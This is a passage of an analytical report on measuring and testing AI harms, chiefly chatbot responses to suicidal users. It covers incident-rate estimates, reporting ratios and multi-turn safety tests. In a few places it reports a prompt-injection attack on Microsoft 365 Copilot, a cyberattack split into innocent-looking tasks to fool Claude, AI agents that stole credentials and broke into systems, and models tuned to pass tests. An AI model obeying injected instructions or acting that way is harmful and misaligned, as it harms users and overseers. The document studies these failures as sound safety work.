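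A hospital's rate of AI-related harm depends on which denominator it uses. Suppose 100 patients suffer harm in a month when AI played some part in their care. That month, the software produced a million outputs, clinicians made 50,000 decisions in response to its recommendations, and AI was active in 10,000 patient visits. The harm rate is then one in 10,000 outputs, one in 500 decisions or one in 100 visits. Santoro notes that many outputs run in the background unseen, while counting visits gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as a decisive one. Decisions are probably the best denominator, provided that hospitals' records identify them.

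A rate for all patients can still hide a much higher rate in one group. If AI harms 5% of a minority who make up a tenth of patients, and 1% of everyone else, the overall rate is only 1.4%. A rate also doesn't show that AI caused the harm.

### A method for comparing two years

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to estimate trends from whatever public data exist. An analyst begins with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harm to count and over what period. Their main example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from a chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The question is how many of these conversations per calendar year involve the chatbot encouraging such thoughts or acts, or failing to discourage them. With a vaguer question, such as whether chatbots cause suicide, an analyst might count deaths in one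 year and lawsuits in the next.

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available:

1. a direct measurement from an authoritative source, such as official crash reports;
2. an estimate that combines several partial sources;
3. a plausible range from experts;
4. no estimate, if the experts can't agree or their range spans more than a factor of 100.

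Incident databases supply the minimum for the harm. The final result is only as reliable as the weaker of the two estimates.

Finally, the analyst compares how fast harm and exposure have grown. If harm has grown more slowly than exposure, harm per use has fallen. The analyst uses the two trends to choose one of four categories.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per use rising** | Escalating: act urgently | Concentrating: protect the people still exposed |
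| **Harm per use falling** | Mitigating: keep monitoring | Receding: continue the current approach |

If either trend is too uncertain, the question is "unclassifiable". The researchers rightly treat this as a useful finding, because it shows which data a government needs to collect.

Comparing harm between two years can be more reliable than estimating the total in one. If a source misses 95% of cases in both years, the missed cases don't affect the percentage change, though a new law or a famous lawsuit could easily change the share that is missed. The label "mitigating" can also mislead, because it would apply to the hypothetical medical chatbot even though it harmed twice as many people in its second year.

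### The estimate for chatbots and self-harm

The number of matches in the incident databases rose sharply between 2024 and 2025, but most of the increase disappeared when the researchers read the entries.

| What was counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD's monitor, AIM | 8 | 77 |
| Separate cases in AIM, without duplicates and general articles | 1 | 3 |
| Matching records in the AI Incident Database (AIID) | 2 | 12 |
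| Individual cases among the AIID records | 2 | 6 |
| Harms that software counted in the AIID records | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with an undesired response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The very wide range for 2025 comes almost entirely from two AIID records. One was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was a survey of harmful chatbot characters. The software treated both as thousands of separate harms.

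Since a handful of news stories could not show a trend, the researchers built their main estimate from other sources, in four steps.

1. They estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week, from ChatGPT's published user numbers, its share of web traffic and the share of its users in the United States. The total grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025.
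2. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a relevant conversation each week. The figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates the share of weekly users whose conversations contain explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
3. They assumed that chatbots gave an undesired response in 60% of these conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. These shares also come from OpenAI's figures, for three successive default models.
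4. They added up the months.

The rate of undesired responses was therefore 2.4 ÷ 4 = 0.60 in 2024 and 4 ÷ 12 = 0.33 in 2025, a fall of about 44%. Exposure tripled, so the researchers classified the trend as mitigating. (The paper prints the change in the rate upside down, as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but the classification is the same.)

To allow for error, they assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random values from roughly those ranges. With these inputs, the rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method counts only the difference, about 69%, as evidence of a direction, and splits it between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to those two shares. The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 9.8% escalating and 31.6% unclassifiable.

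### How much depends on OpenAI?

The fall in the rate from 0.60 to 0.33 does not depend on the 0.15% figure. That figure multiplies both the number of relevant conversations and the number that went wrong, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. If the true share were ten times as high, both numbers would be ten times as large and the rate would fall by the same amount.

What remains is an average of the three assumed failure shares. If the number of users grew steadily through 2025, about 44% of the year's relevant conversations took place by the end of July, 20% in August and September, and 36% from October. The rate for the year is then

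0.44 × 60% + 0.20 × 20% + 0.36 × 8% ≈ 33%

The estimate therefore depends mostly on OpenAI's account of its own progress, applied to every other chatbot in the country. The incident databases barely affect it.

OpenAI chose test cases likely to produce bad answers, and stated that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". It also counted a response as undesired if it did not fully comply with the company's own guidelines, even if the failure was much less serious than encouraging suicide. The totals of 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore probably far too high as counts of harmful conversations. The estimate of relevant conversations may be too low, because OpenAI's 0.15% covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the research question also includes people with less definite thoughts.

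The yearly totals also don't show changes from month to month. Under these assumptions, about 130,000 conversations would have gone wrong in January 2024, more than 600,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025. The rise in the yearly total from 2.4 million to 4 million doesn't show the steep fall in the second half of 2025.

The published probabilities don't account for these problems. The simulation drew values for harm and exposure independently, but both depend on the same number of users, so an error in that number would affect them equally and cancel out. The important uncertainty is in the failure shares. The 58.6% is therefore not a good guide to the probability that chatbots became safer.

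### What could reverse the result

Other companies' chatbots can behave very differently from OpenAI's. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight chatbot set-ups for Singapore's media and technology regulator, with the safety group FAR.AI. A language model played six invented people in a suicidal crisis and held 960 conversations of 20 turns each. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 behaved harmfully at least five times in 10–23% of conversations. The figure was 28–43% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 65–100% for Grok 4.3, and 58–95% for the companion apps Character.AI and Replika.

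These were 2026 products, and the judge was an OpenAI model, which might score OpenAI's style of answer higher. But the differences are too large to apply one company's failure rate to the others.

Even so, including other companies' chatbots would probably not reverse the trend by itself. ChatGPT had roughly two-thirds of users in 2025. If every other chatbot had failed in every relevant conversation that year, the combined rate would have been about 0.56, still below the 0.60 for 2024. The combined rate would have risen only if the other chatbots had also been much safer than ChatGPT in 2024.

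Doubts about how much OpenAI's own models improved matter more. The assumed shares imply that the October 2025 model failed 87% less often than GPT-4o, the default model until August. But clinicians who compared the two models' answers for OpenAI found only 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model. The company also estimated that in real conversations, responses that fell short of its guidelines became 65% less common between the August and October versions. If the 52% and 65% figures are right and comparable, the August version failed about 37% more often than GPT-4o.

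If we keep GPT-4o's failure share at 60%, these figures imply a share of about 82% for the August model and 29% for the October one. The rate for 2025 would then be about 0.53, a fall of only 11%. This calculation is rough, because one comparison used difficult test cases and the other used real traffic, but it uses only OpenAI's own results. If the failure share from October had been 48%, the rate would not have fallen at all.

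Outside tests give some reason to take that possibility seriously. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders to both models. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52, according to a Guardian report summarised by Patient Safety Learning. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that GPT-5 was a large improvement. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that GPT-5 responded harmfully to 12% of self-harm and suicide prompts, GPT-5.1 to 44% and GPT-5.2 to 29%. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and GPT-5.2 in December, months for which the estimate assumes that only 8% of responses were undesired.

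The result also depends on what counts as a failure. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) found that GPT-5-mini scored higher than the older GPT-4o at detecting a crisis in mental health conversations (8.95 out of 10, compared with 8.03), but lower on the safety of its advice (9.28, compared with 9.79).

Chatbots may well have become safer per conversation in 2025. The strongest evidence is OpenAI's estimate from real traffic, but the public data are not enough to show that the whole industry improved.

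### What a government could measure itself

A survey could replace the 0.15% figure and the assumption that users of all chatbots behave alike. In August 2026, *Seeking Help from Chatbots for Suicide Thoughts* (Heo, McBride and colleagues) still described the rate at which people intend to seek such help from chatbots as unknown. The US government already asks adults about suicidal thoughts. According to the review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, about 5.2% of them, or 13.2 million people, report serious ones. The government could ask the same people whether they had discussed those thoughts with a chatbot, and which one.

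The survey would have to be large. Among 1,000 adults, only about 52 would report serious thoughts of suicide. If 20% of them had talked to a chatbot about those thoughts, the margin of error on that figure would be about 11 percentage points. Surveying 50,000 adults would reduce it to about 1.5 points.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) shows that young people will answer related questions. In a November 2025 survey of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21, 19.2% had asked a chatbot for advice when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed. A similar survey a year earlier, with slightly different wording, had found 13.1%. Of those who had asked a chatbot in the 2025 survey, 63.3% had told nobody. But only 58% of those invited took part, and the survey did not ask which chatbot they had used.

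Users are poor judges of whether advice was safe, so a survey would not replace the failure shares. In the same survey, 91.7% of those who had sought advice called it at least somewhat helpful, which may partly reflect chatbots' tendency to agree with people. A government could run tests like Singapore's every few months, with the same invented users each time, to compare companies and track changes. To learn what happens in real conversations, it would also need clinicians to review a random sample from each company, with names removed. The clinicians would not always agree. OpenAI reports that its experts reached the same judgement in 71–77% of cases.

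These measurements would make the estimate much less dependent on OpenAI, though companies would still have to supply the sample of conversations. A regulator with the power to demand records could at least choose which conversations to include.

### Cyberattacks and deepfake scams

The method works worst for deliberate harm, because attackers don't disclose how many attacks they attempt. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many large financial organisations suffer a data breach after an attack that used AI. The telecoms company Verizon reported 117 breaches at large financial organisations in the year to October 2024 and 50 in the following year. But breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300 over the same period. The size of the organisation was unknown in most cases, so the fall may only reflect changes in who sent Verizon data.

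The reports also don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't. They don't provide a usable denominator either, because companies rarely tell Verizon about attacks that fail. At the large organisations, 87% of recorded incidents in the first year and 96% in the second were breaches. If these figures represented all attacks, almost every attack would succeed. Both harm and exposure were therefore too uncertain to classify. Financial regulators may hold better figures, since banks report breaches to them directly.

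An estimate of how many people fall victim to deepfake investment scams can start with reports to the FBI's complaint centre, which received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, though others probably involved it too. In surveys from 2005 to 2017, only 4.8% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. If that rate still held, there would be about 20 times as many victims as complaints. The surveys predate the current wave of deepfakes, so the factor could be quite different now.

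Nobody counts attempted scams either. The number of Americans online is easy to find, but it has been stable since 2023, so dividing by it would make any increase in victims look like an increase in risk per attempt. The researchers suspected that attempts were growing faster than losses, which would mean people were getting better at spotting scams, but they sensibly didn't classify the trend without data on attempts.

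### Comparing reports with other reports

When exposure is unknown, a regulator can still check whether one product attracts an unusual share of a certain kind of complaint. Drug regulators do this with the *proportional reporting ratio*, which Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed on the UK's database of drug reactions. Suppose an AI incident office has received these reports:

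| | Reports of self-harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| All other chatbots | 50 | 2,000 | 2.5% |

The ratio is 10% ÷ 2.5% = 4. If chatbot A had the same mix of complaints as the others, the office would expect only five reports of self-harm about it. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is about 2.4 to 6.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

The result is a *signal*, a pattern that suggests a product may be causing harm and that needs further study. The European Medicines Agency uses the same ratio in its database and calls the results "signals of disproportionate reporting", a term that does not imply the product caused the harm. When Evans and colleagues followed up 481 signals from 1996 to 1998, they found that 70% were known side effects and 13% were probably due to the patient's illness. The other 17% needed further evaluation. Most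 of the signals revealed nothing new, but the method is still useful because the calculation takes only seconds.

The ratio is easy to misread because it depends on all the other complaints. If chatbot A's maker fixes a billing fault and 100 complaints about bills disappear, self-harm accounts for 20 of the remaining 100 reports. The ratio doubles to 8, although the chatbot is no more dangerous than before. A product that causes three times as much of every kind of harm as other products has a normal mix of complaints and a ratio of 1.

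Another dangerous product in the comparison group can also hide a signal. If the office adds a chatbot with 250 self-harm reports out of 1,000, the group's share rises to 300 out of 3,000, or 10%, and Chatbot A's ratio falls from 4 to 1.

Publicity and differences between users also distort the ratio. A lawsuit over one suicide may prompt other families to report the same app, and a companion app for lonely people would receive more reports of self-harm than a coding assistant even if both responded equally well. An office should compare companion apps with one another, remove copied reports and check whether the ratio rose before or after the news coverage. It should not use the ratio to rank products by safety.

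### Phases borrowed from public health

Health agencies often have to respond to an outbreak before they know how many people are infected, so they describe which phase it has reached. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded a case, which may only mean that nobody has looked.
2. **Rare occurrence:** isolated cases appear.
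3. **Rapid expansion:** incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate is high and stable.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent or less severe.
6. **Rare and mitigated:** the controls work and few incidents remain.

A government might only watch for new cases in the first two phases and send investigators in the third and fourth. The phase doesn't always move forward, because a control can stop working.

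The researchers tested whether software could identify the phase from news reports alone. They compared self-driving car incidents in the AIID with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing such cars. The two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match. The software assigned both series the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This is strong evidence against any automatic warning system that relies on counting news stories.

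The researchers therefore recommend that a panel of experts decide the phase, with the statistics as one input. As an illustration, they read the AIID's reports and identified three turning points in California: Waymo's first recorded incident in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in 2022 and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. Two of these matched important changes in the official collision data. But the researchers already knew the history, and they assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous. Their turning points mark changes in how many cars were on the road, which are useful to know but are weak evidence of the risk per mile. A fairer test would be to give the reports to experts who had not seen the official data.

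For deepfakes, the researchers estimated exposure from the number of "stars", a kind of public bookmark, that users had given to eight deepfake programs on the software site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months. After further adjusting for public interest, they found that risk had jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months of data. However, a star doesn't show how many fake videos someone made, and people who use a commercial app may never visit GitHub.

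Human judgement also determined the final label. The six-phase rules placed deepfakes in the "endemic and mitigated" phase, but the researchers chose "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any control had produced a lasting reduction in the risk. This was reasonable, but another panel could have decided the opposite from the same data, so a government using this approach should publish the panel's reasons along with the phase.

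## How can reports of harm improve the testing of AI systems?

A single report of harm can reveal a failure that testers had not thought to look for, although it can't show how common the harm is. Testers can then check whether other models have the same failure and whether a fix has worked.

### From a report to a test

The work takes six steps, and an outsider can do some of them without the company's help.

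| Step | What the evaluator needs | Are the company's records necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the case | The whole conversation or list of actions, with dates and the product's version | Not if the user saved the conversation |
| 2. Find the probable cause | Hidden instructions, filter results, recent changes to the model | Yes, in most cases |
| 3. Write a scenario that reproduces it | People who know the field, such as nurses or crisis workers | No |
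| 4. Run it on current models from several companies | Access to the models and enough money for many runs | No |
| 5. Compare the results with the companies' claims | The test questions and scoring rules behind each claim | Yes, if the company published only a summary |
| 6. Repeat after the fix | The date of the change and the same scenario | Not for the test, but yes to check real conversations |

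The third step takes the most judgement. The scenario should keep the feature that probably caused the failure and change the details that didn't matter, such as names and places. A second version that differs only in the suspected feature helps, because a difference in the results then points to the cause. Testers also need harmless conversations for comparison, because without them a chatbot that recommends a crisis line to everybody would get full marks. They must also decide what a good answer would be, since the report shows only a bad one.

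Models answer the same question differently each time, so one run proves little. Even if a model passes 100 runs without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 3%. In a product with a million such conversations a year, that would mean 30,000 failures.

A good test result may also not reflect how a system behaves in real use. *Beyond Simulations* describes a check of 20,000 real conversations with a mental health AI system to see whether the risk estimated from test questions was right. Only the operator or someone with access to its logs can run such a check.

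### Finding the cause

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose a framework for the second step in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*. It borrows from accident investigation in aviation and other industries, and sorts causes into three groups:

- **System factors** are the developer's choices, including the training data, the standing instructions and the software that connects the model to its tools.
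- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a tool with too much access or a web page with malicious text.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in what the agent noticed, understood, decided or did. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

The first two groups usually lead to the third. In 2025, for example, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential data without the victim doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

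The malicious email was a contextual factor, and the failure to filter it out was a system factor. But the public information doesn't show which cognitive error occurred. Copilot may have treated the attacker's instructions as the user's, or it may have correctly identified them as someone else's and followed them anyway. Each error calls for a different test. To determine which occurred, an investigator would need the logs, the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked, and a record of Microsoft's repair. The written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

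Developers may not keep these records for long. In 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers opt out of storage. A report made two months after the event could come after the records are deleted, so the framework recommends longer storage where agents do risky work, such as handling money.

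Several causes can also combine to produce a problem. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, excessively flattering. OpenAI later suggested that several changes had caused this together, although each had looked beneficial on its own.

A *fault tree* is a diagram that engineers have long used to study how events combine to cause an accident. The engineer starts with the harm and works backwards, asking which events had to happen together and which would have been enough alone. For instance, harmful advice reaches a chatbot's user only if the model writes it *and* a filter fails to block it. The model might write it because the conversation is long *or* because the user has disguised the request.

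Suppose the model writes harmful advice in 2% of long conversations about self-harm, and the filter misses 10% of harmful advice in general. If the two failures are independent, the advice reaches users in 0.2% of these conversations. But if the model and the filter both assess each message on its own, a conversation that causes one to fail will often cause the other to fail too. If the filter misses 80% of the harmful advice in these long conversations, the advice reaches users in 1.6% of them, which is eight times as often. A company that tested the model and the filter separately would not detect this higher rate.

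Fault trees work best for harms that consist of distinct events, such as data theft. They are harder to draw for gradual harms, such as a user becoming dependent on a chatbot over several months.

### Long conversations and the death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his plans and helped him carry them out. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

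A tester needs only a plausible failure to reproduce, whereas a court has to decide what caused the death. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages in Adam's conversations for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. It says only 23 of them scored above 90% confidence. If these figures are right, most of the individual warnings were uncertain, but the increase was an important warning. A test that sends one message and scores one reply cannot reproduce that increase.

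If ChatGPT recommended help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says in its defence, a test that checked only for such recommendations would have passed it repeatedly, which suggests a second gap in testing.

The choice of test can greatly affect a model's safety score. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers about self-harm in every case on the company's standard test. On a newer test made up largely of longer, more realistic conversations, GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers in 84.9% of cases involving an intention to self-harm and 73.5% of those involving self-harm instructions.

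The Raine family alleges, based on similar figures in another OpenAI document, that the company had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with single questions. The drop doesn't measure the effect of conversation length alone, because OpenAI also deliberately made the new test harder.

OpenAI provided stronger evidence in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the family sued. It acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It said ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but break its rules after many more messages. This confirms the general weakness, but not what happened in Adam's case.

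### Do the models of 2026 still have this weakness?

Researchers have since tested longer conversations. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that open-source models gave safe answers to 85–100% of first messages, but that these first answers did not reliably predict how the models behaved later in the conversation.

To find out whether gradual disclosure is itself a problem, testers have to keep the information the same and change only when the user reveals it. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, did this with three mental health support workers. They wrote a conversation of 21 user messages about everyday tasks, such as what to cook. The user also gave five hints of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep and loss of appetite. One version put all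 five hints in the last message, and the other spread them out, one every five messages.

The support workers decided what the final reply should do, which ranged from gently suggesting help to putting the task aside. They expected almost the same response to both versions. The table shows how often each model met their standard.

| Model | All hints in one message | Hints spread over the conversation |
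|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The lowest figures partly reflect a demanding standard. GPT-5.5 suggested some support in 71% of the conversations with scattered hints, but usually not firmly enough to pass. The researchers also scored only the last reply, so a model that had suggested help earlier and didn't repeat it would have failed. A Claude model scored the replies, which might raise doubts about Claude's lead, but its scores closely matched those of a researcher who checked 80 replies.

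*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is especially relevant to Adam Raine's case because it tests chatbots with simulated users in his age group. Twelve clinicians helped design conversations with users aged 13 to 17, and the team ran 32,555 of them on 18 chatbots. Whenever a chatbot offered help or refused a request, the researchers could copy the conversation and continue each copy with a different reaction from the teenager, which shows how much that reaction affects the rest of the conversation.

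The chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable safety criteria. When the researchers gave them the user's age and told them to focus on safety, the figure fell to 24.9%. Failures involving emotional dependence dropped from 54% to 15%. But the chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time, so these changes helped least with indirect disclosures, which are also hard to test with single messages.

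A third study, *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026), used 2,550 scripted conversations to test how 17 chatbots respond when a user refuses help. When the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of conversations. The user then refused up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten.

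It is unclear which of these is safer. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of replies. The Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, but rarely recommended outside help again. Only 2% of all replies that urged users to seek help asked what was stopping them, a standard question in suicide prevention training. If a test scored only one of these behaviours, the chatbots' ranking could depend heavily on which one it scored.

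### Checking the repair

After the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a May 2026 update that uses short safety notes to carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The company reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It gave no starting score, so the share of safe responses could have risen from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%.

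GPT-5.5's score of 3% doesn't disprove these claims, because the tests measured different things. OpenAI concentrated on acute danger, while Peart and colleagues used hints that fell short of a crisis and tested the model without the extra safeguards in ChatGPT. Their results do show that nobody should apply OpenAI's figures to people who mention their distress only in passing. Running the same 21 messages through ChatGPT itself would be a better check, and wouldn't require OpenAI's logs.

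Testers should also check each new version. Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of consecutive chatbot versions, and in every pair the newer version stopped recommending help sooner. In the two OpenAI pairs, the newer version stopped after about half as many refusals on average.

A newer lawsuit makes further testing more urgent. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy who died in April 2026, allege that ChatGPT reinforced harmful ideas about death over three months, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). No court has established this. But he died after OpenAI's 2025 changes and before the May update, so testers could use his conversations to check whether the update covers what the earlier changes may have missed.

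### Choosing which harms to test

Incident records can also reveal whole subjects that developers neglect. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) collected 461,181 model cards (documents in which developers describe their models) from Hugging Face. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and 52,983 of those still contained the unfilled template. The researchers extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the cards and compared them with 967 risks from academic and industry research and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

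| Type of risk | Share of developers' mentions | Share of researchers' risks | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxic content and technical failures | 81% | About 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control over decisions | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

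Malicious use, which includes fraud, made up a share of incidents more than five times its share of developers' mentions. A tester could start with a recorded case, such as the deepfake videos used to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars, and check which video tools would make similar ones.

The comparison has weaknesses. Developers often copy model cards, and 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates. A company may also test for fraud without mentioning it on the card. The incidents come from news reports, which cover deepfakes more than slower harms. Overreliance accounts for only 2% of incidents, but a testing programme that left it out might miss people who depend on a chatbot for emotional support. Testers should use these shares to look for gaps in testing, but also consider severity when deciding what to test first.

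Public AI institutes could be good at turning reports of harm into tests because companies sometimes give them early access to models. The British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024. It is unclear how systematically these institutes use incident records to choose tests. Singapore's technology regulator has tested how chatbots respond to people in suicidal crises, a subject that lawsuits had already made prominent. An institute could go further by reviewing new incidents every three months, designing tests for severe ones that no existing test covers, and publishing which incident led to which test.

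### Where these tests fall short

A test based on one case may be too narrow. Peart and colleagues used a single user's voice, in English, over 21 messages, whereas real conversations can continue for thousands of messages over several weeks. Varying the scenario helps. Mock and colleagues turned 106 scenarios into 983 versions, although all of them begin with a harm that somebody has already recognised.

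Companies can also train their models to pass tests. OpenAI planned to stop publishing its standard test because recent models scored almost perfectly, so the results no longer showed whether safety was improving. Nepal and colleagues found near-perfect first replies, perhaps for a similar reason, since laws and earlier tests both focus on the first reply. Their data can't show whether this is why.

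The best defence is to keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. Outsiders can't check whether a secret test is fair, so it would be better for a public institute to hold the scenarios than a company that sells a competing model.

Sometimes nobody can rerun the original case. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, the same month the Raine family sued. Tests on newer models can show whether the danger remains, but not what happened to Adam. An investigator studying his case would need the version he used, with the same instructions, filters and stored memories about him. Ezell and his co-authors recommend that companies record exact versions and settings, and give investigators secure access to the system after severe incidents.

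The hardest harms to reproduce in testing are those that depend on where people use the system. Suppose an AI tool that drafts clinical notes gets the dose wrong in one note out of 500, or 20 notes out of 10,000. If doctors have time to check the notes and catch 95% of the errors, one gets through. In a crowded emergency ward where doctors catch only half, ten get through. The model would get the same test score in both places, so an evaluator would have to watch the staff at work to find the difference.

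## Which risks will a record of past harm miss?

Every test built from an incident report begins with a harm that somebody suffered, noticed and linked to AI. Many harms never meet all three conditions, and a few would be so large that no government should wait for the first report.

### Harm without an event to report

Incident forms record what happened and when, so they can miss harm that has no specific date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. It also notes that companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness.

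Suppose 10 million people use such an app, and it raises the share who are seriously lonely from 20% to 22%. The app has made 200,000 people seriously lonely, but none of the 2.2 million seriously lonely users can tell whether the app is the reason. A reporting office might hear from nobody, or mostly from people the app did not affect. Only a study that followed similar people with and without the app could detect the difference, and Bengio and colleagues found little long-term research of this kind.

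Other harm happens at a definite moment, but the victim can't see it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that developers can fairly easily train a language model not to insult a group. The same model may still associate that group with different words and traits. A job applicant would notice an insult but not a slightly lower score. Investigators can find this bias without waiting for a complaint, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

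### Hidden misuse and interacting systems

People who deliberately misuse AI try to hide it, so the record mostly contains the attempts somebody caught. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked group had used its model Claude in a large cyberattack. The attackers split the work into small tasks that each looked innocent, and did not tell the model what they were for. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, argue that the attack would not clearly have been reportable under the draft guidance on Article 73 of the EU AI Act, because the harm came from many tasks together.

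Anthropic could at least see the tasks, but when somebody runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has any logs. Somebody who uses AI to prepare a biological weapon also harms nobody until they use it, so a record of past harm will contain nothing about the weapon while the police could still stop them.

Harm can also arise between systems that each work as intended. In Germany, petrol stations' pricing programs began to react to one another, and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them. Each driver paid a little more and had no reason to suspect AI. Researchers could detect the effect without any complaints because German petrol stations must report their prices to the competition authority. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and cut nearly $1 trillion from market value within minutes. The crash was obvious, but anyone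 filling in an incident form would have had no good answer to the question of which system was responsible.

### Harm before release

The public record often covers the most capable models least, because developers use them internally before releasing them or never release them. OpenAI did not intend to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about Hugging Face but not about RubyGems.

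Legal uncertainty may be part of the reason. The EU's AI Act applies most clearly to models on the European market. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the Hugging Face attack, went on sale on 9 July, during the incident. An incident that involved only internal models might not have to be reported.

Outsiders had some chance of noticing both incidents, because the agents acted on other people's systems. If a model quietly corrupted its developer's own safety research, or a spy stole the weights of an unreleased model, nobody outside the company would have anything to report.

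### What a clean record proves

A record of past harm cannot include a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. A long period of safe use is still some evidence of safety, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose that every use of a system has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and that the uses are independent. The chance that *n* uses all pass safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest value of *p* that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is the one for which

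(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

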